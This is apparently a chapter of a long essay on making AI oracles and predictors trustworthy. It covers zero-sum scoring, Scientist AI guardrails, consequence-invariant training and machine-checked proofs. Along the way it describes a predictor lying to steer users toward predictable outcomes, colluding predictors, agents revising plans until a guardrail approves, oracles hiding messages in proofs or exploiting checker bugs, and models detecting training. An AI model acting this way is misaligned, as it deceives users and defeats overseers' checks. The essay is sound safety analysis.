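Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast up to 70% leaves the patient with a 90% risk, and any forecast above 70% cuts the risk to 20%, so every forecast is wrong. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, because it is the closest a forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care that would save most of these patients. Hudson repeats the remark that "a dead human is more predictable than a live one", which suggests that a very powerful predictor could score better by making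 forecasts that lead to deaths.

### Advice on which action to take

An obvious response is for the hospital to ask how likely the patient is to die with extra care and how likely without it, rather than how likely the patient is to die overall. The forecast affects the patient through the hospital's reaction, and each of the new questions specifies that reaction in advance. These questions also suit an advisory system better, since officials mostly want to know what to do.

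The hospital can do only one of the two things, so it can score only one of the two forecasts. The predictor can therefore influence which forecast gets scored. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed in 2010 that if a user always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single predictor will lead the user to the action they would actually prefer.

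Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, an earlier version of the paper with the hospital example, reproduces their illustration. A user wants a project to succeed. Plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B has 25%. If the predictor reports both honestly, the user picks plan A, and the predictor expects a log score of ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it instead reports 20% for plan A and the honest 25% for plan B, the user picks plan B. The predictor then expects

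0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56

The lie improves the predictor's score and halves the user's chance of success. Nobody will discover the lie from the results, because nobody tries plan A and the forecast for plan B was honest. In the hospital, the same incentive favours withholding care. A death rate of 90% is more predictable than one of 20%, so the predictor scores best by reporting a 90% death rate without care and a higher one with it.

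This is worse than an ordinary error for an official overseeing the system. The official still has the formal power to choose and uses it sensibly given the available information, but that does not solve the problem. Checking the system's record would not help either, because every forecast that anyone checks against the outcome is accurate.

Hudson discusses two existing ways around the result with a single predictor. The user can choose at random, giving every action at least a small chance, so that any of the predictor's forecasts might be tested against what happens. But a ministry can't credibly promise to pick a catastrophic policy one time in a thousand, and very small chances would require enormous amounts of training data. The user can also let the predictor choose the action and reward it in proportion to how good the outcome is. That works if somebody can specify how good every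 possible outcome would be, a task that many people hoped oracles would let them avoid.

### Two predictors marked against each other

Hudson's own remedy is to ask two predictors and pay each one the difference between its score and its rival's:

reward of predictor 1 = s(p₁, outcome) − s(p₂, outcome)

where s is a strictly proper rule such as the log score, and p₁ and p₂ are the two forecasts for the action that the user took. The rewards always add up to zero. With more than two predictors, each one's score is compared with the average of the others'.

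In Hudson's basic version, the user takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each plan and then picks the plan that looks best. Suppose one predictor is honest about the two plans and the other repeats the lie that plan A has only a 20% chance. The user sees 50% and 20% for plan A, goes by the 50%, and chooses it. The honest predictor expects −0.69, as before. The liar expects

0.5 ln 0.2 + 0.5 ln 0.8 = −0.92

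so it loses about 0.22 to its rival. Exaggerating doesn't pay either. If the liar claims that plan B has a 60% chance, the user is taken in and chooses plan B, but the liar then expects to lose about 0.25. The user suffers in that case. The protection is that a predictor interested only in its reward would not make the claim.

The subtraction works because steering the user towards a more predictable plan raises both scores equally. Two honest predictors each expect a score of zero whichever plan the user picks, so neither gains by changing the user's mind. In an equilibrium, no predictor could do better by changing its report alone. Hudson proves that, with two or more predictors who all know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads to the plan the user would choose if they knew everything, and the predictors report honestly about that plan.

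Hudson also proves that among rules that treat outcomes, actions and predictors alike, only zero-sum rules can achieve this. We should therefore not expect honest advice of this sort to emerge from a training scheme designed for something else.

The options must also be specific. In Hudson's example, a professor asks where to eat lunch but not what to order. A predictor could still steer the order, for instance by forecasting that the professor won't enjoy the meal, so that the professor chooses something cheap. Listing every dish at every restaurant reduces that influence but produces a very long list. The professor can repeatedly compare two halves of the list and discard the worse one, which reduces 1,024 options to one in ten steps.

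Forecasts for plans the user rejects are less reliable because predictors lose nothing by making modest errors in them, though they also gain nothing by lying. A user who wants good forecasts for several plans can choose among them at random. With two predictors, the user can leave unacceptable plans out of the random choice.

### What the predictors must know and want

The proof assumes that all the predictors have the same information. If one has better information than its rival about plan B, it can expect to beat the rival whenever the user chooses plan B, so it has an incentive to steer the user there. Using two copies of one model makes large differences in information less likely. Hudson identifies unequal information as the main theoretical problem still to solve.

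The proof also assumes that the predictors do not collude. Suppose both say that plan A has a 20% chance. The user chooses plan B, and each predictor gets zero, the same as if both had been honest. Either could now gain 0.22 by telling the truth about plan A, so predictors that care only about their reward would not keep colluding. But two copies of a system that wanted the user to choose plan B for some other reason could forgo the 0.22. Zero-sum marking therefore removes only the incentive to steer the user that the marking itself creates.

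Economists have encountered this problem with human experts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) considers a company whose divisions forecast demand for their own products. An expert may skew a forecast to win research money for their division, and the paper develops scoring rules meant to keep such experts truthful. Any such rule has to outweigh what the expert stands to gain from the decision, and nobody would know how much a superintelligence with hidden aims stood to gain.

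Hudson tested zero-sum marking in a small artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user with random preferences usually chose whichever action looked best. Hudson then trained predictors with a signal that included the effect of their forecasts on the user's choice, which is about the most direct way to encourage steering.

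Predictors with no safeguard learned to steer the user towards actions that were easy to predict, which made them the most accurate on the actions the user took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results improved throughout.

In another experiment, Hudson took predictors that had already learned to steer outcomes and tried to train them to stop. Removing the incentive to steer reduced the behavior, and scoring two slightly different forecasts from the same model against each other reduced it faster and further. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, the number of predictors and the way the user combined their forecasts. The networks were tiny and could not form a plan or cooperate with a copy of themselves, so the results provide little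 evidence about collusion.

### Whether ordinary training would produce such a forecaster

These results all concern a forecaster that accounts for its own influence and picks whatever report scores best. A system trained on past events need not do this, because its predictions cannot change what has already happened, so training does not reward influence. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes one such method, in which a language model writes several chains of reasoning about a question and training favours those whose forecasts came closest to the actual outcome.

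Even training on the results of published forecasts can be fairly benign. Suppose the newspaper's engineers measure how often bank runs follow a given forecast and publish that frequency as the next forecast. If they start at 50%, they observe 47.6% and publish that, and the forecast gradually falls to 10%. If they start at 65%, it climbs to 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, several methods of this type lead to fixed points or close to them. They think such a system would probably be safer than one that maximizes its score, because it reports its actual estimate and does not select among fixed points to serve a goal. A first forecast of 65% would still lead to a panic, but only because of an unlucky starting point.

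Hudson lists four ways a forecaster might come to steer events anyway. First, it might search for the forecast with the best expected score, either because its developers built it to do so or because training happened to produce such a search. Second, competition might favour steering. If clients keep whichever forecasting service has the best record, services whose forecasts make themselves come true will tend to survive, even if no developer intended it. Third, a model trained only on historical data might respond badly when it can influence what it predicts. Fourth, developers might one day build powerful models by some method other than the small corrective updates used today.

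Competition seems the hardest route to dismiss, because it doesn't require the model to plan anything. Consequence-invariant training is meant to remove the incentive during training by ensuring that the effects of a system's answers on the world never influence how the system is adjusted, but customers could still choose the service with the best record.

Feedback from published predictions already causes problems in much simpler systems. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026), which looks for ways to detect whether a model's predictions are changing outcomes, reviews earlier findings that routine retraining can worsen models whose predictions do so, a particular concern in healthcare. When human intermediaries rely too heavily on a model's predictions, they accept its mistakes, and the model's rate of false alarms rises after it trains on the resulting records. This happens without any steering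 by the model.

Trials on a small group may not reveal the problem. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from one group, such as an app's existing users, and then make predictions about everyone. In the worst case, the existing users behave as predicted while the wider population does the opposite. A ministry that tested an oracle in one cooperative city could become far too confident in it. Rodemann and colleagues also find that the more a model's predictions change the world, the harder it is to learn from the results.

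### Honest numbers in misleading categories

Even an honest forecast depends on which outcomes it lists. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a manager deciding whether to replace an old software system. The manager values exceeding the target at 10, meeting it at 9, a minor failure at 5 and a major failure at 0. The old system's chances of these outcomes, in that order, are 5%, 65%, 25% and 5%, and the new system's are 45%, 30%, 5% and 20%. The old system has the higher expected value, 7.6 against 7.45.

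Now suppose the forecast lists only "success" and "failure". The old system has a 70% chance of success and the new one has 75%. A manager who assumes that the outcomes within each category are equally likely will value the old system at 7.4 and the new one at 7.75, and will therefore switch. Every number in the forecast is true, but the forecast omits that the new system's failures are mostly major ones.

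Hudson and colleagues prove that no scoring rule can reliably get a single predictor to provide the simplest set of categories that contains everything relevant to the decision. It can be done with two predictors, where one proposes a set of categories and the other may split them further. Both are rewarded for simplicity, but if the split changes the user's decision, the second predictor gets a large reward and the first is penalized. The first predictor therefore does best by leaving out only distinctions that wouldn't change the decision.

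The experimenters tested this on language models, with computer code in place of policy. A model saw two solutions to a programming problem and chose which tests to show a weaker model, the judge, which picked the better solution from the test results alone. When the experimenters just asked for tests, Claude Opus 5 supplied nearly 14 on average. Pressing it hard for brevity reduced this to just under two, but the judge then chose less accurately. When the prompt explained the two-predictor game and asked the model to maximise its score, it supplied fewer tests than under the ordinary prompts, and the judge chose more accurately. The experimenters ran only the opening move of the game, so no second model challenged the selection.

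They also trained eight open-weight models on the rewards from a version of the game. Six came to use fewer tests, and the judge's accuracy fell significantly for only one. The solutions were already written, so the choice of tests could not affect their quality. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether a model can be trained to tell a weaker reader what matters, while the evidence on steering events still comes from toy worlds like Hudson's.

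## Training a predictor with no stake in the outcome

Erasures and zero-sum marking both base a forecaster's reward on events that happen after it answers, then try to cancel the bad incentives this creates. Scientist AI drops the reward. Its predictor learns from a fixed body of evidence, and engineers may not use any effects of its answers to adjust it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and joint winner of the 2018 Turing Award, proposed the design with twelve co-authors in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

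Most work on oracles starts from a finished superintelligence with goals of its own. Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed that their oracle would send an escape message whenever doing so served its goals, and designed their setup so that it never would. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, want to intervene earlier, by training the AI inside the box so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences at all. They call such a predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. If the training works, the predictor has no reason to send an escape message.

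### Where unwanted goals come from

Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* traces the goals of current models to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge amount of human text. The people who wrote that text had aims, so the patterns the model learns include aims such as staying alive and keeping control of one's circumstances. In reinforcement learning, trial and error strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model may be rewarded for solving a problem with a checkable answer, completing a task in the outside world, or behaving in ways that human raters approve of. Approval is a vague criterion, and a model can meet it by flattering or deceiving the rater.

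Scientist AI has a separate remedy for each stage of training. It changes the form of the training data so that the predictor does not learn to imitate people, and it forbids rewards that depend on an answer's effects. LawZero's overview of the design describes agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances", the means of acting on the world. LawZero hopes to make the system as intelligent as possible while restricting its goals and means of action.

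### One question, from training data to guardrail

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of someone who asks how likely it is that doing X, Y and Z will produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin.

A process that Bengio and colleagues call contextualization sorts every record in the training data. It labels direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven results as facts. It labels everything else as a "communication act", a record that a particular source said a particular thing at a particular time. A forum post claiming that X, Y and Z produce a toxin becomes "this user wrote on this date that X, Y and Z produce the toxin", which is true even if the post is wrong. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that declares its product safe. The dataset records that the company said so but leaves open whether the product is safe.

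The truth of each claim in the data is treated as a latent variable, which nobody has recorded but which may explain what people did record. If laboratories in several countries report the same yield for a reaction, one fact about chemistry explains all the reports, whereas a theory about who says what needs a separate explanation for each. Training must include "the claim is true" among the candidate explanations for every claim. This should let people ask the predictor about the chemistry itself, while an ordinary language model is closer to predicting what a chemist would write.

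The ideal answer is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating it starts with a prior, which assigns a weight to every possible causal account of the world and favours shorter ones. The weights then shift towards the accounts that best explain the data, and the posterior probability of a statement is its average probability across all the accounts, using the new weights. Nobody can calculate this exactly, so a neural network, the predictor, approximates it. Bengio and colleagues call an answer honest, even if it is wrong, when it follows from the prior, the data and the range of models considered, without regard to the effects of giving it.

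The predictor can answer at once, or it can draw on an explainer, a learned component that proposes intermediate statements. Suppose the explainer proposes "step Y gives a stable product". If the predictor gives that statement a 60% chance, and gives the user's statement 85% if it is true and 10% if it is false, the answer is

0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.55

The 55% comes from LawZero's example, and the other numbers here are illustrative. A real system would average over several sets of such statements. It could also show the user the statements and the predictor's probability for each as an explanation.

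Before anyone sees the 55%, a guardrail checks what releasing it would do. The designers have specified a harmful event, H, in ordinary language. The guardrail asks the predictor how likely H is if the answer goes out and how likely it is otherwise, and calculates

added risk = logit P(H | released) − logit P(H | withheld)

where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. If the added risk reaches a threshold, α, the system replaces the answer with a symbol meaning "no prediction".

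In LawZero's example, releasing the answer would lead to a 30% chance of harm, so the user gets only the symbol. LawZero doesn't give the chance of harm if the answer is withheld. If that chance were 1%, releasing the answer would multiply the odds of harm by about 42, an added risk of 3.7 in log-odds. If it were 29%, the added risk would be only 0.05, and the same answer might be released.

The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but withholding a forecast from a ministry in the middle of an epidemic can lead to deaths. Bengio and colleagues accept that such cases need a separate analysis of the threshold. The predictor also estimates the danger of its own answers, so the guardrail is not an independent check. If the predictor wrongly judges that telling the user "55%" would be harmless, the guardrail will not block that answer.

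### Consequence-invariant training

Bengio and colleagues apply consequence-invariance to the training objective, each update, and the choice among saved versions of the model. This means that none of these may favour a predictor because of the past, present or possible effects of its answers.

The rule excludes reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making chatbots agreeable, because the reward depends on how the answer affects a rater. It also excludes training agents on tasks in the outside world, because the reward depends on what they change. Some less obvious kinds of feedback are excluded too. For example, a company may not release three versions of a predictor and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, since those forecasts may have come true because they influenced events. A reward for valid mathematical proofs need not break the rule, because a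 proof is valid whatever people do after reading it.

The predictor may still forecast the effects of its own answers, and the guardrail depends on this. Suppose the ministry publishes a forecast and half the city leaves. Engineers may include the exodus as an observation in the data for a later predictor, but they may not use it to correct the current one.

Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance mathematically, in terms of swapping possible futures. If two futures share the same past and are equally likely under the prior, one can exchange their labels everywhere, including in the predictor's questions and answers. Consequence-invariant training treats the original and relabelled predictors identically because it favours neither future.

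In one example, a counter moves one step left or right at a time, and whatever probability the predictor announces for a step to the right, from 25% to 75%, becomes the true probability. To steer the counter to +5, a predictor would announce 75% when the counter is below 5 and 25% when it is above. But left and right are interchangeable, so a consequence-invariant predictor that announces 75% at +3 must announce 25% at −3, which makes the counter more likely to move away from +5. It therefore can't steer the counter to +5 from every starting point.

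The predictor could still steer the counter to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap and have not worked out how much protection real-world symmetries would provide. They require only the training process to be invariant, because a half-trained predictor will make lopsided errors by chance.

### Why a dangerous predictor should be rare

A predictor with no incentive to steer could still cause harm by accident. Training starts from random settings and never quite reaches the ideal posterior, so the resulting predictor's remaining errors might happen to be disastrous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail in place would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit set by the designers. They argue from three premises that training will seldom produce such a predictor.

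The first premise is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In the example given, the predictor is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to a large number of initially healthy users. To cause H, the predictor would have to rate a long series of slightly damaging replies as safe, for one user after another. The premise doesn't cover harm that one modest mistake could cause, and LawZero's own toxin question seems close to such a case.

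They also argue that predictors with this pattern of errors are rare. They sort predictors into "loss bands", groups with about the same total error. A predictor can be wrong by a given amount in countless ways, almost none of which would harm the chatbot's users. They suppose 100 critical replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 occasions for error. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any particular one of these errors, and the errors were independent, the share making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

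The last premise is that training does not select for dangerous predictors. Training will favour some predictors in a band over others, but under consequence-invariance it receives no direct signal about which would cause harm. It could therefore favour the dangerous ones only by coincidence.

The theorem combines the last two premises. At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell

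R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training starts, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell. The probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is the average of these shares across all the bands, so it can't be higher than that either. If R_shell were one in a billion and C_bad were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

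Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem is just algebra once one assumes a limit on C_bad. The argument depends on whether the two numbers are small, and nobody can compute either directly.

10^−20,000 is a poor guide to R_shell, because a neural network's errors share causes. A single bad rule, such as treating every warmly worded reply as harmless, could produce all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in some band had that rule, R_shell would be at least 1%. Bengio and colleagues stress that the theorem does not assume independence, and their more detailed version counts only the independent errors that a harm requires. They also concede that harmful predictors could stop being rare if harmful errors barely affected a predictor's total error.

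The premise is also hard to test because R_shell describes untrained networks, which almost never predict well. In the low-error bands where a useful predictor would end up, R_shell covers only the rare untrained networks that predict well by luck, and nobody could sample enough of these to count the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching narrow bands for dangerous examples. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none would not confirm it.

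For readers who reject the limit on C_bad, the paper offers a simpler result. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior and becomes as safe as the posterior would be behind the same guardrail. This result gives little assurance about a real predictor that stops short of the ideal. It also assumes that the ideal is safe, which checking answers one by one does not establish. Suppose each answer adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a disaster, the guardrail's threshold is 0.2, and the increases add up. Fifty answers would all pass, and together they would raise the chance of disaster from 0.1% to 13%.

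### Objections and replies

Evan Hubinger's worry that training might produce a model with long-term aims applies here too. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a model could do harm only by making the same coordinated errors, which the theorem covers whatever their cause. They also require training to give safety questions a guaranteed minimum weight, which increases the penalty for errors on those questions.

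This reply mostly shifts the disagreement to the size of C_bad. If training easily finds models with their own aims, C_bad is large and the theorem guarantees little. The absence of a signal pointing towards such models is a reason to expect C_bad to be small, but it doesn't establish how large C_bad is.

Another objection is that a model's answers need not reflect what it has worked out internally. Researchers call extracting this information "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that the explainer must put its reasons into words, and that the predictor's probabilities for those statements affect the final answer. An explanation added only for show would clash with the predictor's other probabilities, and training would penalise the inconsistency. They accept that this would not reveal knowledge the model cannot express in language.

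The distinction between facts and claims may also not hold outside science. The data will contain many measurements in chemistry but few plain facts about, say, what a government intends, so the predictor might treat "x is true" there as meaning "people generally say x". Bengio and colleagues answer that a fact usually explains many claims at once, and that the same words name the fact and the claim in every subject. They present this as an assumption to test, for example by checking whether the predictor's answers stay consistent when a question is paraphrased or translated. They promise less on moral questions, since the predictor is not guaranteed to converge on moral truth even if it exists. The ministry could ask the predictor how many people would die under each plan, but it should not rely on its answer about which plan is fair.

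A more practical objection is that useful AI must search, run experiments and use tools, so competitors would overtake a system that only predicts. Bengio and colleagues would put those activities in a scaffold of ordinary code that surrounds the predictor and that people can inspect. The scaffold runs the search and gives the results to the predictor, which is not rewarded for what the search achieved.

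### What the argument leaves out

The safety argument covers only goals or patterns of deception that arise inside the predictor. It does not cover errors caused by too little data or computing power, people who use an honest predictor to do harm, or people who rig the prior or the data beforehand. It also concerns a single predictor, so it leaves open the problem of rival oracles that respond to each other's forecasts.

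The largest gap in the proposal may be contextualization, which requires sorting a large part of humanity's written record into facts and claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but provide no algorithm for it. Any falsehood labeled as a fact would mislead the predictor, though treating doubtful records as claims reduces this danger. Because the data must be contextualized, LawZero does not plan to start the predictor from an existing language model, which would have been convenient. Bengio and colleagues still think that experiments with one could supply useful evidence.

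The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and the design has not yet been shown to work in practice. In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, an enthusiastic profile, reported that LawZero planned to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. The governments of Canada and Germany have provided CAN$300 million for the project, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

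In a published experiment, LawZero researchers disturbed a language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models, existing ones with 8 to 32 billion parameters, often answered perfectly. One of the disturbances, dropout, is a common training technique, so a model that can detect it might be able to tell when it is in training. That would make good behaviour during training weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The experiment did not test Scientist AI.

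The predictor will first be used to guard other AI systems. Be Giant describes it as monitoring agents such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini and blocking an action if the estimated risk is too high. Lu and Bengio give the example of an agent proposing to install a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and the surrounding code then allows the patch, blocks it or refers it to a person.

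The predictor in such a system may have no goals, but the agent does. Bengio and colleagues leave the safety of the combination to future work. An agent that keeps revising its plan until the guardrail accepts it will tend to find a plan whose risk the predictor underestimates. Ordinary errors by the predictor could then let a harmful plan through, without the coordination that the rarity argument relies on.

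### What people still decide

When Scientist AI serves as an adviser, the official still asks the question and decides what to do with the answer. But people make many of the important decisions earlier. Designers choose what counts as harm, how much added risk to allow and which records to treat as facts, and they write the rules for forecasts that influence events. In the newspaper example about the bank, the scaffold could follow an explicit rule that picks the self-confirming forecast of 10% over the one of 90% because it predicts less harm. Lu and Bengio also propose that people set an agent's goals and boundaries and list the decisions that need human approval.

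Bengio and colleagues admit that a definition of harm that could withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. They think an imperfect definition is enough here because it affects only the guardrail and their analysis of the system. But the definition still gives the designers a lot of power over outcomes, at the official's expense. If the guardrail withholds a forecast, the official must do without it. If the predictor serves as a guardrail for an agent, it takes over most of the intermediary's work, and people see only the cases the system refers to them.

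Honest probabilities give an official some epistemic access, but not enough on their own. Suppose the ministry asks whether a new vaccine will prevent severe illness in at least 80% of recipients, and the predictor gives this a 90% chance. If nobody asks about fertility, the answer won't cover it, even if the predictor could have predicted the vaccine's effects on it. If the designers counted infertility as a harm, the guardrail might withhold the forecast, but the official still wouldn't learn what was wrong with the vaccine.

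A single outcome can't show whether 90% was the right probability. The ministry would need many similar forecasts to check whether events given a 90% chance happen nine times in ten, and it may never face enough similar epidemics to do that. The explainer's statements could help more than the number. For example, if they show that the forecast depends on the virus not mutating, the official can ask a laboratory to look for mutations. But the official can't tell whether the reasoning is sound if it depends on biology that no virologist understands.

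## Acting only on results that people can check

An official who can't follow the biology behind an answer may still be able to test the answer. On 8 September 2026, mathematicians at OpenAI announced that 10,000 autonomous AI agents had found a singularity in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reported that other mathematicians had confidence in the result because a computer had checked the proof in Lean, a language made for checking proofs. They did not have to trust the agents or retrace what each one had done.

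Doing the same with a superintelligence would mean treating it as an untrusted supplier. Whatever its motives, people would act only on results that pass a test they run themselves. The counterfactual oracle and Scientist AI, by contrast, both try to remove a system's reasons to deceive. Relying on tests works only where a test exists, and many of the questions a ministry would ask don't have one.

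### Hard to find, cheap to check

Suppose a health ministry delivers vaccines to 100 clinics, each on either Monday or Thursday. The timetable must obey a long list of rules, each about three clinics. For example, at least one of clinics 12, 40 and 71 must take Monday. Computer scientists call this kind of puzzle 3-SAT. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible timetables, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. But if an oracle proposes a timetable, a clerk can check it against each rule. The oracle's reasons for choosing that timetable don't affect whether it obeys the rules.

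P versus NP is the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. If the answer is yes, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), one could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Nobody has shown that P equals NP, but AI systems now find many such proofs anyway. In 2022 Fortnow thought that an AI able to fill in the details of his informal proofs was still a long way off.

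For some questions, people can easily check a positive answer but not a negative one. If the oracle produces a timetable, they can check it against the rules. But if it replies that no timetable can satisfy the rules, there may be no short way to confirm that, so an oracle that wanted to delay the deliveries could falsely claim it. There may also be no short way to confirm that a timetable is the best one possible.

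A checked answer can also be correct but harmful. An oracle might give a thief the two prime factors of the 600-digit number that protects a bank's messages. Anyone can verify the answer by multiplying the factors, but the thief can also use them to read the messages.

People can judge other advice only by following it, and sometimes they can't judge it even then. If the ministry closes schools for six weeks on the oracle's advice, officials won't learn how many people would have died if the schools had stayed open.

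### What a proof checker guarantees

To use a proof checker, someone writes a statement in a formal language with exact rules. The proof is a chain of steps, each of which must follow from the axioms, the definitions and the earlier steps. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step breaks the rules. The check doesn't depend on how the proof was found, so a person, a language model or a superintelligence can supply it.

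If the kernel works correctly, acceptance guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but the statement may not mean what its readers think. Someone also has to check which axioms the proof uses, because they could include the claim that was supposed to be proved.

The strictest way to use a checker would be to build an oracle that outputs only proofs. A person writes a statement, the oracle supplies a proof, and people see only whether the checker accepted it. That verdict is a single bit, which gives the oracle less room to persuade people than most low-bandwidth answers do. If people also read the proof, the oracle regains some of that room, because a theorem has many valid proofs and the oracle could choose one whose comments and labels carry a message.

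A superintelligence might also find a bug in the kernel and use it to get a false statement accepted. Running several checkers written by different people makes this harder. Checkers can't make the oracle answer, though, and when it returns no proof, the statement may be false or too hard to prove, or the oracle may have withheld a proof.

The largest proof of 2026 shows that people can be confident in a checked result that nobody understands. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted 17.4 million lines of Lean, written with the company's model Claude, that prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), every independent checking program run on the proof accepted it. Andrew Sutherland, the MIT mathematician who ran most of the checks,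 said "I have no understanding of the proof, and nobody does", but he was more confident in it than in any other proof he had seen. The statement being proved was safe from tampering because Lean's shared library contained a reviewed definition of the hypothesis before the proof existed.

Ordinary mathematics offers less certainty than outsiders may think. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow says he gave up on fully understanding some landmark results and trusted the authors and other readers instead. He also recalls checking every step of a difficult manuscript as a graduate student, yet having no intuition for it when his adviser asked. A machine-checked proof can leave an official in the same position, knowing that one exact statement is true but unable to tell what would happen if an assumption changed slightly.

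### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The timetable puzzle was at the centre of another result that autumn. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which dates from 1999, said that there is some constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case, where n is the number of variables (here, clinics). On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written refutation. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of the new algorithm, apart from a smaller factor, as

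2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

Dividing the exponent by n leaves log log n / √log n, which approaches zero as n grows, so it eventually falls below any c. But it shrinks slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, it equals 1 for 65,536 variables and is still one half for 2²⁵⁶ variables, a 78-digit number.

OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound than the printed theorem. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but the exact formula above has not been checked in Lean. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, the computer scientist Szeider read the Lean statement and confirmed that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. He also calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the printed bound does an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input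 that any computer could store. A ministry that bought this version because of the proof would get a correct program, but it would still search through all the possible timetables.

Anthropic refuted the hypothesis independently. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and the publication page describes human understanding of the paper as "some parts". AI models wrote the Lean proof, and other copies of the same models reviewed it. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) points out that AI models, not a mechanical check, also compared the Lean proof with the printed one. Lean's kernel verifies the Lean proof, but the assurance that it matches the printed paper comes from the same kind of system that wrote both.

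This matters little for a famous hypothesis that can be stated in one line, and within days two researchers had posted simpler proofs that people could read. It would matter much more if a superintelligence with its own aims translated a long safety requirement into code and a copy of that superintelligence approved the translation.

People can guard against this by keeping the theorem statements away from the system. The developer gasstationmanager stores them in a separate directory and uses two other programs to confirm that the AI's proofs prove those statements (*Updates*, 2026). Checking the translation is also easier when there are few statements to read. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that names its twelve main formal statements, so a checker can read those instead of 249 pages.

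### Proofs about 123 software libraries

Proofs can also cover software, which a ministry needs more often than theorems. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Anthropic and its partner Theorem report that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Programmers usually look for crashes in such libraries by fuzzing, or feeding a program huge numbers of odd inputs. Claude's proofs cover 239 of the entry points that fuzzing tests use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs guarantee that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Fuzzing could never try all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

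The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in a widely used library that let certain inputs overflow its memory.

The guarantee applies to a model of one type of processor and of the Linux operating system. It also provides almost no assurance that the libraries work correctly. A library for reading documents would pass even if it returned the wrong text every time, as long as it didn't crash. For zlib, the data-compression code in the Linux kernel, Claude also proved that the code follows its published standard, which was possible because engineers had written that standard decades earlier.

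### A program that meets its specification

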